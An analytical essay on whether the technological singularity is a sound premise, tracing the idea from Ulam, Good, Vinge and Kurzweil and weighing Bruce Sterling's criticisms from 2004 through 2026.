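# Is the technological singularity a sound premise? The argument, its critics and the case made by Bruce Sterling

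## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, after which minds far more intelligent than present-day humans shape events that people can no longer foresee or control. In the best-known version, this happens because machines become good enough to design better machines, which design still better ones, and soon they surpass the people who built them. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, science fiction writers spread it, and it has had a large popular following since about 2005.

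The idea has also had steady opposition. The novelist Bruce Sterling, for example, has argued since 2004 that the singularity is undefined and close to a religion. The first difficulty in judging the dispute is that people use the word to mean different things. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, some of which contradict each other. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the term, means a long acceleration of technology. The forecaster Theodore Modis means the moment when acceleration stops and growth begins to slow. Another of the nine meanings is that progress becomes literally infinite at some date. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think that plausible, but the mathematical sound of the word has led some readers to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

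### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The use of "singularity" in this sense goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) mentions a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

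Ulam's short passage does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word, though later writers credit von Neumann with it. In his own published writing, von Neumann worried about technology in general. He argued in an essay in the June 1955 issue of *Fortune* that the world had become too small and too badly organised for the technical progress within it. Fabius Maximus' blog post *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints the essay.

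The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism. Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes that remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such ideas, and dates Good's first version of the argument to 1959. In another early version, Good (1962) wrote that if we could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, we could probably build one with that of a human baby for many times the money, and match Newton as a baby for a little more. If we then educated that machine, taught it how it works and asked it to design a larger and more economical one, an "explosive development in science" would follow.

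I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the widely quoted definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be a runaway process of machines designing better machines, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

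Documentary maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who repeat this passage usually leave out two things. One is the condition Good attached to the last sentence, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The other is the paper's opening line, where Good says human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was both hopeful and nervous. He thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, which it didn't, and he never used the word "singularity". Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

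Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism. After a short magazine piece in January 1983, he wrote a series of stories whose characters return from suspended time to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. Brand retells the plot in *The Singularity*, a chapter of a 1999 book on long-term thinking. The characters work out that inventions that once took years had begun to take months and then days, at which point the record stops. Brand also explains the metaphor, which comes from black holes. When a large enough star collapses, nothing, not even light, can escape from inside a boundary called the event horizon. At the centre is the singularity, where the known laws of physics no longer yield predictions. Vinge argued that forecasts of human affairs would fail in a similar way. In a later talk,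 Vinge (2005) added that the mathematical analogy requires only that some regularity breaks down, not that anything becomes infinite. He also described the singularity, with a smiley, as "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay written for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, fixed the modern meaning of "singularity". Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. A friend had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising things "within thirty years" for thirty years, so he committed himself to dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up"; large networks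 might do so together with their users; people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the brain itself.

Vinge used evolution to explain why progress would speed up so much. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, because each variation has to be tried in the real world. Humans can run experiments in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at machine speed would have roughly the same advantage over humans that humans have over other animals, and they could build still more intelligent successors even faster.

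Vinge did not look forward to this. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said the era after the singularity could be "pretty bad". Humans might go extinct, and perhaps that was not the most frightening possibility, given the various ways people treat animals. He admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

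Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, is more optimistic. It rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress speeds up. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, another replaces it. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against, Eden, Moor and colleagues lay out the reasoning in steps. The argument is that technological progress has been accelerating for a long time, and there are good reasons to expect it to go on accelerating for at least several more decades. If it does, the results will transform human bodies, minds and societies, so such a transformation is likely.

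Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. He put the singularity at 2045, when he thought the machine intelligence built that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He called it a "rupture in the fabric of human history". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition, in which the change extends even to "death itself". He expected humans to take part by merging with their technology. This differs greatly from Vinge's prediction, in which he compared humans to rabbits, but both are called the singularity.

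### Three schools that disagree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI and a believer in the intelligence explosion, grew frustrated with the confusion over what "singularity" meant. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted believers into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

The accelerating change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, observes that technological change speeds up, while people expect the future to change about as fast as the past did. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as you can't know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move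 unless you play chess as well as it does. The intelligence explosion school, which descends from Good, holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence leads to further improvements in both. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims, though all called "the singularity", tend to contradict one another. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Suppose somebody extends that curve to 2099, well past the date at which machines overtake people, and reads off how powerful computers will be. This is reasonable on the strong version of accelerating change. A strong believer in the event horizon has to refuse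 to answer, because minds that no human can second-guess will have made the decisions in between. A strong believer in the intelligence explosion has to say that the curve is far too low, because once machines do the designing, progress runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

Some writers fit more than one school. Yudkowsky places Vinge in the event horizon school, but in his 1993 essay Vinge also calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, and Sandberg notes that the essay uses the word in several senses.

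### A quantity, a growth rate and a break

Philosophers who want a testable claim have looked for what these accounts share. Eden and colleagues define a singularity hypothesis as any text that predicts both acceleration and discontinuity. The philosopher David Thorstad builds on their work in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) and identifies three components: a quantity, its accelerating growth, and a discontinuity in human history caused by that growth. The quantity is usually machine intelligence.

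Some versions of the singularity track a quantity other than intelligence. One of the earliest versions came from the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed to measure progress by the amount of coal that society burned. According to Eden and colleagues, he worked out a formula for the length of each phase of history and concluded that the series would end around 2025. Kurzweil counts the computations per second that a fixed sum of money will buy, and other writers use economic output.

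Splitting up the claim also makes it easier to see which part a critic rejects. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for instance, accepts that change is accelerating and may lead to superhuman intelligence, but he denies the break. He thinks the step would matter no more on a cosmic scale than many earlier ones.

Thorstad, who rejects the hypothesis, argues against the version about machines, which holds that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement, with each improved system going on to improve itself or its successor. He notes that its defenders have a great deal of growth in mind. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require a general intelligence at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

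The term is also ambiguous about who becomes superintelligent. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) distinguishes a scenario in which software surpasses humans, which writers usually describe as a threat, from one in which enhanced humans surpass the rest of us and overcome disease and ageing, which they usually describe as a triumph. According to Eden, newspapers confuse the two and add the killer robots of *The Terminator*, a scenario that almost no serious author defends.

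### Two readings

For someone who only wants to know whether to take the idea seriously, a rougher division is more useful than nine meanings or three schools. On the self-improvement reading, the singularity is AI speeding up AI research fast enough to produce far more capable systems in a short time. A person who holds this reading has to believe the following:

- AI systems can do the work of AI research, including the parts that now need good researchers.
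- The systems that come out of this research are better at it than the systems that went in.
- For a while at least, these gains come faster than further improvements get harder to find.
- Nothing else that the process needs, such as chips, electricity or time to run experiments, stops it before the systems have become far more capable.

Those are claims about engineering and economics, and any one of them could fail while the rest held.

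On the apocalyptic reading, the singularity is a sudden event that affects everybody, brings either salvation or doom, and leaves nothing recognisable as history afterwards. This reading is much harder to believe than the others because all of those conditions have to hold. By 1999, Brand was reporting that some enthusiasts had agreed on 2035, give or take a few years, as the date of what they called the "techno-rapture". Yudkowsky called this reading "apocalyptism" and described it as the dreaded fourth meaning, which people invent for themselves after reading a blog post about a newspaper article, and in which some crazy nerds expect some huge, unspecified nerd thing to happen.

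Popular accounts tend to combine the first reading with several beliefs it does not need, most conspicuously immortality. Whether anyone can halt human ageing is a question of biology, and a company might fully automate its AI research while people continued to age. Nor does the hope of overcoming age by enhancing the human body depend on machines that improve themselves. Mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, appears in the literature Thorstad reviews as something very advanced AI might make possible if all went well. It would come after the self-improvement loop, if it came at all, and no step of the loop relies on it.

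Good's definition concerns performance at intellectual activities and does not require the machine to be conscious. If a program discovers a better way to train AI systems, the discovery is real whether or not the program has an inner life. Vinge did write of computers that were "awake", but he put the word in quotation marks.

The self-improvement reading also doesn't require the transition to happen in a single day. Eden and colleagues found accounts in which it takes a few hours and others in which it takes years. If AI research ran several times faster for five years and produced much more capable systems, while newspapers, elections and lawsuits carried on, the self-improvement reading would be right and the apocalyptic one wrong.

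Some defenders have made this distinction themselves. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) argued for an intelligence explosion in a chapter that opens by listing what they were not claiming, because the public associated the word "singularity" with several ideas they did not want to defend. They told no detailed story about the future, reasoning that a series of probable steps soon becomes improbable as a whole, and they did not assume that Moore's law would continue. They still thought that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. The self-improvement reading can therefore lead to a prediction of catastrophe, though that takes further premises about what the resulting systems would do. The founders did not keep the readings separate, and Vinge's essay includes both the feedback loop and the end of the human era.

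Perhaps for this reason, specialists now use the word less. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes it as inconsistently used and no longer common among alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

### Fast, slow or never

Specialists still argue about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A "fast" or "slow" takeoff refers to how long this passage takes, not when it starts, so someone can expect human-level AI next year and still expect a slow takeoff.

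In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. In a soft takeoff the transition takes years, and people might disagree even afterwards about when it began and ended. He put Kurzweil's view in this category, which fits the sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates. A hard takeoff happens without obvious warning signs, perhaps in less than 100 hours. Vinge saw reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, since it would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change and might be beyond any rational planning. He could imagine a hard takeoff starting as the side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of an arms race.

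Later authors divide the scale differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to many academics, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years, as Thorstad reports. A two-year transition is therefore soft in Vinge's terms and moderate in Bostrom's, though many people outside the field would call it alarmingly fast.

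Vernor Vinge, the man most responsible for the term, took seriously the chance that the singularity might never happen. In his 1993 essay he granted that "maybe it won't happen at all" and said one sign of this would be hardware improvements leveling off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. In 2005 he suggested a law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, leaving people with extremely powerful machines but little software that made good use of them.

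Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, defined the singularity as the creation of beings who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, with consequences as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. He then supposed that nobody ever works out how to write the software needed to create them. In this scenario, large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for faster chips disappears, so manufacturers stop improving them, although physics would have let them continue. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined elderly nerds in care homes in 2040 asking what had happened to the singularity. He sketched three long-term futures that might follow: a return to nuclear standoff, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a cycle of collapses and recoveries, which he considered much more plausible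 than the golden age.

He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. But he was speaking in a lecture series run by the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years, and its audience had heard Bruce Sterling treat the subject much less favorably in June 2004.

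## Bruce Sterling's case, from 2004 to 2026

Bruce Sterling is an American novelist and journalist who has spent most of his career writing about how machines change people. His novel *Schismatrix* (1985) is a space opera in which one posthuman faction remakes itself through genetics and another through machinery. A year later he edited *Mirrorshades*, the anthology that brought cyberpunk fiction to a wide readership. He can hardly object that the singularity is too strange, since he had already published stranger futures himself.

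In October 1994 Sterling also gave designers in San Francisco a talk on the limits of the computer revolution, *Science or Fiction* (Sterling, 1994), which survives in an unverified copy from a mailing list. He assumed that "no revolution continues forever", but he thought most of the limits were weak. He saw the physical limits receding faster than anyone could reach them, and he thought the speed of light would only lead engineers to link a million chips instead of building one enormous chip. A shortage of talent didn't worry him either, since one per cent of humanity came to 57 million possible programmers. He considered software patents and computer viruses more serious. He also remarked in passing that the world had "luckily" been spared genuine artificial intelligence so far.

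### The talk of June 2004

On 11 June 2004, Sterling gave the Long Now Foundation his talk "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole". The recording, *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity*, lasts an hour and sixteen minutes, but the usual source is the short summary that Brand published three days later. Brand mostly paraphrases, and only the sentences he puts in quotation marks are Sterling's own words. The famous line that the singularity "has no business model" is not among them, though Sterling wrote it himself in 2013.

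Sterling's most searching argument is about the word "intelligence". According to Brand, Sterling called the singularity a problem of definitions, with a lot of "sci-fi handwaving around this magic term". If people don't define their terms, he said, "it is very easy to divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed".

The joke has a serious point. Speed is progress divided by time, so if each gain in intelligence shortens the wait for the next, the wait shrinks towards nothing and the speed, on paper, goes to infinity. But the calculation only works if "a gain in intelligence" means the same thing at every step, and Sterling thought nobody had said what it meant. A listener who commented on the talk that September, in the MetaFilter thread *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), also took away the point that no one clearly defines the singularity.

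This claim of Sterling's bears most directly on the argument's central premise, that AI research produces systems that are better at AI research than the ones that went into it. It seriously weakens the view that intelligence is a substance that a machine can have a thousand times more of. It does less to weaken the self-improvement reading if defenders of that reading talk about tasks instead, because someone can time how long a system takes to find a better training method without settling what intelligence is. Sandberg found hardly anyone who believes in the infinite speed.

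Sterling next complained that the singularity is "an end-of-history notion" and, like most such notions, "is showing its age". Brand paraphrases him as saying that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. Computer networks had accelerated wildly, but water networks hadn't, and people were running short of water.

Sterling's complaint is about the idea of a break in history, so it applies to the apocalyptic reading. It was also a bit early, since the period Vinge had named would not begin until 2005. Sterling's example of water pipes is a better objection, because it counts against the claim that technology as a whole is speeding up, which is roughly Kurzweil's position. It counts against a feedback loop inside a few software laboratories only if those laboratories turn out to need something that improves no faster than water pipes do.

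### The bomb, LSD and computer viruses

Sterling then found three earlier events that resembled a singularity: the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb arrived suddenly, changed the world and brought hopes of a new era. In Brand's summary, "Mr. Atom" turned out not to be our friend and then blended in with humanity's other tools and problems. LSD feels as if it is changing the world, but by 2004 it was mostly gone. Viruses multiply exponentially across the internet. Sterling had already used them in 1994 as an example of growth running into trouble, describing them as a sort of disease that limits computing.

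This is a good list of things that people expected to change everything and then got used to. It is a rather odd comparison with Good's runaway process, though, because none of the three does what Good described. A nuclear chain reaction feeds on itself for a tiny fraction of a second, but the bomb doesn't design a better bomb. A dose of LSD doesn't produce a better chemist, and a virus copies itself, usually without improving the copies. The precedents are therefore evidence against the apocalyptic reading, in which some novelty abruptly ends ordinary life, but not against Good's runaway process.

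The atomic bomb is also an awkward example for Sterling to use to calm people down. Although it did become a familiar part of life, people had good reason to fear it in 1945.

Sterling was rudest about the believers. He thought the idea was catnip for intellectuals, and he imitated them: "Wow, if we smart guys were more like we already are, we'd be godlike." He compared them to virus writers, a loose association of passionate and basically gentle people whom the police could easily round up. He said they did not need to motivate voters or raise funds, because they had "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph" and expected to be superhuman soon anyway.

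Sterling sorted reactions to the singularity into five kinds. Most people don't know about it and don't care. Transhumanists look forward to it with some arrogance, and more passive believers wait for what Brand's summary calls the "Rapture of the Nerds", a comparison with religion that many other writers have made. A dwindling group is terrified of it, and a resistance wants scientists to give up selected lines of research.

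Sterling's mockery doesn't refute any of the argument's premises. Whether software can improve software doesn't depend on whether the idea flatters the people who believe it. The mockery is a fair criticism of the habit of predicting an event by extending a curve and then just waiting for it. That habit goes with the apocalyptic reading and with the strong version of Kurzweil's view. The criticism is hard to apply to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value and is trying to prevent one. Sterling put frightened people in a separate group, and expected them to move on soon to a more fashionable apocalypse.

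### Life on the other side

Vinge had argued that nobody can say anything about life after the singularity, but Sterling thought a few things were fairly certain. In Brand's paraphrase, the people living then wouldn't feel that they were "post" anything, and most things would seem banal to them. The change would be messy, and death would still make everyone equal. There would be several singularities, on different schedules, and more would keep arriving.

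A believer in the self-improvement reading could accept nearly all of that, giving up only the premise of a single, total event and the claim that it is unknowable. But Sterling assumed that people would still be around afterward to find things banal. Vinge thought that humanity might go extinct, and Sterling's remark about banality doesn't address that possibility.

The unknowability also annoyed Sterling as a writer. *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*, on the blog ArtLung, contains a passage transcribed from the audio, independently of Brand. In it, Sterling says a singularity is a great setting for a novel "but makes very little sense otherwise". He describes it blowing through, ripping everything apart and leaving pieces of itself behind, "bending the plot any way I want", like the gods on the plains of Troy. He asks why science fiction writers are using a grand mathematical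 notion as a source of "plot coupons", the tokens an author hands out to move a story along.

Sterling is talking about novels, but his complaint also applies to forecasts. A forecaster can explain any outcome by assuming a machine clever enough to do anything, so the assumption explains nothing. This is a fair warning against filling gaps in an argument with superintelligence, but it doesn't show that nobody could build such a machine.

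### What Sterling granted

Brand describes Sterling as treating runaway technology both as "a genuine threat worth alleviating" and as a fantasy that deserved dismantling. "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about," Sterling said. Brand also counts him as a sympathiser with the resistance to such technology. Its best-known member was Bill Joy, the computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 had called for researchers to relinquish the most dangerous technologies.

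Brand records only that one sentence on the subject, so it would be unwise to build a theory on it. But anyone who worries about industrialized cognition has accepted that industry taking over human cognition, the way it took over weaving, is at least worth thinking about. If that can happen, machines can do intellectual work, which is where the self-improvement reading starts.

Sterling was also generous to Vinge. He said the singularity had proved a rich idea, and that in science fiction it is "more important to be fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". He quoted Vinge's description of a future without superhuman minds, a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and said it sounded like a great description of the present.

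That evening, Sterling also seriously considered how humanity might slow a runaway technology. He suggested that scientists could reverse their order of prestige, giving the greatest honours to responsible restraint instead of the most dangerous new discovery. He imagined a Nobel Prize for relinquishment.

Or commerce could destroy scientific prestige by turning scientists into mercenaries, "put-upon Dilberts and top-secret mandarins". He thought that would still be dangerous. In the grimmest route, the technology would first level a few cities. Frightened people might then accept a world government that used intense surveillance to hunt down suspect technologists: "Into the steel cage, Mr. Singularity." He conceded that benevolent non-governmental organisations might do the job more gently.

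In 2004, Sterling saw commercialization as one way to slow a dangerous technology, though not a very safe one. By 2013, it had become his main reason for expecting a singularity not to happen.

The MetaFilter listener thought the talk's key point was that singularity theory assumes "a lot of people and institutions let a singularity happen". Brand doesn't say this as directly in his summary, but the remark helps explain the lists. On this view, governments, funders and scientists could permit or refuse the singularity.

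Sterling ended with the loss of the future, a problem he thought was becoming acute. He thought people needed a motivating picture of what comes next, and the knowledge that more will come after that. "The future is a verb, not a noun," he said. Treating a singularity as a final destination makes the future a fixed endpoint rather than a continuing process.

### "It's just not happening"

Over the following years Sterling directed more of his criticism at artificial intelligence itself. In March 2006 he told a technology conference that computers are boxes of circuitry that don't "know" things and are not "smart" in any useful sense. Boing Boing (2006) reprinted the text.

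Sterling's reasoning is clearer in a later speech, EPIC's *Radical Evolution*, the transcript of a keynote he gave around 2011 to ethnographers who work for businesses. He sorted the talk about each of four fast-moving fields (genetics, robotics, information and nanotechnology) into melodrama, policy problems and what was likely to happen. He put artificial intelligence under melodrama because, he said, science fiction writers "always try to construe technologies as dramatic actors". He expected robotics to produce a cheap household gadget, run from Google's cloud, that would vacuum, find shoes and catch rats for reasons its owner neither understood nor cared about.

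He also advised his audience to look for signs that technology is about to transform human beings where people have the means, a motive and the opportunity to try it. His examples were disabled people, athletes, the military and laboratories. He argued that somebody would have to produce lab rats that aren't really rats before anybody met a human who isn't really human.

That is a sensible way to look for early symptoms, and in January 2013 Sterling applied something like it to the singularity. The website Edge (2013), which put one question a year to well-known thinkers, had asked what people should be worried about. Sterling replied in four paragraphs that they should not worry about the singularity. He wrote that, twenty years after Vinge's essay, "All the symptoms are absent". He said that computer hardware was not accelerating beyond all hope of control, and that machines were no closer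 to being "self-aware" than they had been in the 1960s. He added that wireless devices drawing on a shared cloud had replaced the old picture of a mind in a box with the computing power of a human brain.

This is the easiest of Sterling's claims to check, and it concerns whether the process has started rather than whether it could. But the symptoms he chose were not ideal. Around 2011 he had expected Moore's law to continue, which implies exponential growth, so his denial about hardware depends on the words "beyond all hope of control". Self-awareness is irrelevant because Good's argument requires only performance.

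The self-improvement reading doesn't strictly need faster hardware either, since a software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Its symptom would be AI systems doing useful AI research. Few people would have claimed to see that in 2013, so Sterling was right about that year, but AI companies have since begun to measure it.

The rest of Sterling's answer is about motive. "A Singularity has no business model", he wrote, and "no major power group in our society is interested in provoking one". His example was Google, which had just given Kurzweil, the singularity's chief evangelist, what Sterling called a straight engineering job. He argued that Google, despite its interest in self-driving cars, was a firmly commercial enterprise and would not finance an "eschatological cataclysm" in which superhuman intelligence abruptly ended the human era. He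 quoted a pope's advice, "Be not afraid", and returned to the glut of technical riches, which he described as a junkyard with mayhem in it but no "AI Rapture".

Sterling attacks the premise about inputs, that the process won't stop for lack of something it needs. He argues that money and will are missing. As he words it, this argument fits the apocalyptic reading almost perfectly, since no board of directors will approve the end of the human era. On the self-improvement reading, nobody has to approve that. A company only has to pay for a tool that makes its own researchers faster, and then for a better one.

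The phrase annoyed people. Later that month, Edge's *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* (2013) included part of a response by a writer who admired Sterling's work and described him as "itching to start a giant fight among futurists".

Sterling's own work also poses a difficulty for his case. One of the four groups in his keynote was the military, a major power group that doesn't need a business model. He singled it out because it isn't in a consumer business, doesn't have to worry about everyday budgets and will do extreme things for an advantage.

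### Actress machines

Two years later, Edge asked *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), and its editor, John Brockman, wondered whether such machines might have feelings or expect civil rights. Sterling rejected the premise in his answer, *Thinking Machines*, which begins "Since machines don't think, I need a better metaphor". The metaphor he proposed, at least for a while, was "Actress Machines".

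Sterling argues that real intelligence has gender, because human brains do, and most of them are female. If the brain's intelligence is Turing-computable, meaning that a machine could reproduce it by following a definite series of steps, then its femininity should be too. Someone might object that femininity is too mushy and physical for software, but Sterling answers that the same is true of everything else a human brain does. He adds that men's thinking is also gendered. Yet nobody in artificial intelligence was working on artificial femininity, which he took as one of many signs that something was wrong with the whole idea.

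This expands on Sterling's 2004 objection that "intelligence" was a magic term nobody had defined. He now says that people who use the term have in mind a whole human creature, and that they can't extract one part of it and call that the intelligence.

He may be right, which would count against mind uploading and machines meant to resemble people. But a believer could reply that femininity is computable and that no one has had a reason to compute it. The self-improvement reading also does not require machines to reproduce a human being or to be conscious.

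Sterling knew the standard way to avoid defining thought. Weblogsky's *Are computers intelligent?* (2012), by his friend Jon Lebkowsky, reports on a talk Sterling gave at the University of Texas for Alan Turing's centenary. Turing had replaced the question of whether machines think with whether they can do what thinking beings do, which people can test without defining thought. In 2015 Sterling returned to the original question and answered that machines do not think.

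The Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02015* (2015) summarizes Sterling's answer in one sentence, saying that it isn't useful to wonder only about the intelligence of AIs and that people should discuss how others use them to gain money, power and influence. This is a shift from 2013, when he argued that nobody who mattered had a motive. The two pieces discuss different things, a cataclysm in 2013 and ordinary products in 2015. But if people with money and power are behind the products, it is harder to be sure that they will never pay for anything more drastic.

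### Mardi Gras, then Lent

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and *Newsweek* ran Sterling's essay on the excitement the following summer. He wrote that he had seen a lot of computer crazes, but this one was "sheer Mardi Gras". He thought it would be improper to be stern with people dancing in the street in costume, and that one should enjoy the carnival, knowing that Lent was coming "with all its penance and remorse". The standfirst of *It's Here!* (Sterling, 2023) calls the recent advances "startling" and predicts disillusionment, mature regret and new monsters. Rudy Rucker, another cyberpunk novelist, said his friend's trademark was to explain an ultramodern technology and then sneer at it.

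In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, Sterling says tech manias had become common because they spread easily through social media and make money for anyone who cashes out in time. This craze was different, he says, because the builders were on social media too. Coders were sharing their software and business plans on GitHub and Discord, and techniques that big companies might have kept secret were public. Mobs of volunteers were building AIs "at fantastic speed". Sterling called it a wonderful spectacle, "especially if you're not morally and legally responsible for the outcome".

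Part of the essay is about monsters, including Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from an internet forum about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. In Sterling's *Newsweek* version, the AI is so powerful that it travels through time and kills anyone who gets in the way of building AIs. The original works without time travel, as long as people can foresee the threat and give in to it. Sterling's version, which he compared to the Terminator, is more lurid and much easier to laugh at.

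With Mardi Gras and Lent, Sterling is forecasting a mood and a market. Investors may well regret a craze, but the technology can go on improving while they do, as the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash ruined many companies. The essay therefore counts against the feedback loop only insofar as the loop depends on the supply of money. It is also a little hard to reconcile with his 2013 answer that nobody who mattered saw a reason to build such a thing. A decade later, volunteers were building something very fast, and Sterling worried about who would answer for it.

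### Slop and acid

Every January, Sterling and Lebkowsky hold a public conversation about the world's affairs on the WELL, an online community that dates from the 1980s. In *State of the World 2025* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2025), Sterling discussed "slop", the common word for the floods of worthless text and images people make with AI. Before the 2020s, he hadn't expected anyone to regard the output of advanced artificial intelligence as brainless goo.

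He then argued that "slop is not inherent in AI as a technology" but is "a business practice" with commercial origins, a distinction many critics of AI don't make. His evidence was that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had not won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for slop. He added that he read a lot of machine translation, which sometimes invents things but never degrades a text into slop. In his view, people produce the worst slop in bulk to attract the programs that index the web, not for humans to read.

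By 2025 Sterling had moved a long way from describing a box of circuitry that doesn't know anything. He accepted that AI could do scientific work of the highest rank, and he blamed its failures on the people selling it. The laboratory he credited belongs to Google, the company he had singled out in 2013 as too businesslike to finance a cataclysm. Crediting it with work that won a chemistry prize didn't contradict that claim, but a commercial firm had evidently found a reason to pay for very ambitious AI.

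Sterling returned to motive in *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2026). He had been reading a 91-page document from the Tengchong Forum, a Chinese gathering that reported hundreds of scientists, entrepreneurs and financiers among its guests. The document sets out ten technological visions for 2049, the first of which is artificial superintelligence. Sterling wrote "I think it's a manifesto", and didn't consider it propaganda or hype when he compared it with Chinese documents he had read in earlier decades.

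In 2013 Sterling said that no major power group "in our society" wanted a singularity. That claim can still stand, though it looks narrower now, because the Chinese forum belongs to a different society and its vision of machines working in synergy with humans is far from a singularity.

When another member of the community admitted to having grown old and cynical waiting for such things, Sterling said he felt the same. But he wondered whether some of them might more or less happen "in a Chinese way". He gave the example of flying cars, which had been a byword for bad futurism for decades. He suggested that a self-guided delivery drone is technically a flying car, but without the private owner, the garage or the driver. He still doubted that it would be much use.

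Sterling did this for the third item on the list but not for the first. Only he could say whether he would accept the self-improvement reading as a singularity on a technicality.

A few days later, Sterling told his and Lebkowsky's readers that he had long expected a world with fewer and fewer people in it, but "didn't anticipate at all" that it would fill up with "people-like statistical-parrot entities" that can hear, talk, see, translate and make jokes. He called them a sort of artificial people-putty for the cracks in a society that is splitting up. The trend was so strange that it felt to him more like "a collective hallucination", and he imagined that people might wake up from it some year.

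Sterling had also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about business. In 2004, in Brand's paraphrase, the singularity felt like a leftover from the dot-com bubble, with no way of making money. In January 2026 Sterling wrote that the American urge to speculate about science had gone "straight into market speculation". Companies now sold visions to support their share prices, promising a Mars colony when they were really selling satellites. He called it "megacorporate sci-fi as grift". He wasn't writing about the singularity in particular, but if he is right, a grand story about the future no longer needs a business model, because the company is selling the story itself.

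Sterling returned to the LSD precedent on 12 January. Professionals whose judgement he respected had been telling him about Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on request, and saying things like "we may be solving all of software" and "I have godlike powers now". Sterling told his and Lebkowsky's audience that writing software this way felt like a Ken Kesey acid test, one of the 1960s parties where the novelist and his friends handed out LSD. He wouldn't believe that the acid was godlike, but he was "ready to believe that it's like acid". He finished with "Log on, Lean In, Slop Out", a slogan adapted from Timothy Leary.

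In 2004 Sterling said that LSD feels world-changing and that it was pretty much gone. In this post he repeats only the first point. The comparison is a shrewd description of people excited by a new tool, who are often poor judges of what it has done for them, but it reveals little about the code they write with it. An acid trip leaves nothing that anyone else can inspect, whereas a programmer who feels godlike has also produced a program that other people can run to see whether it works.

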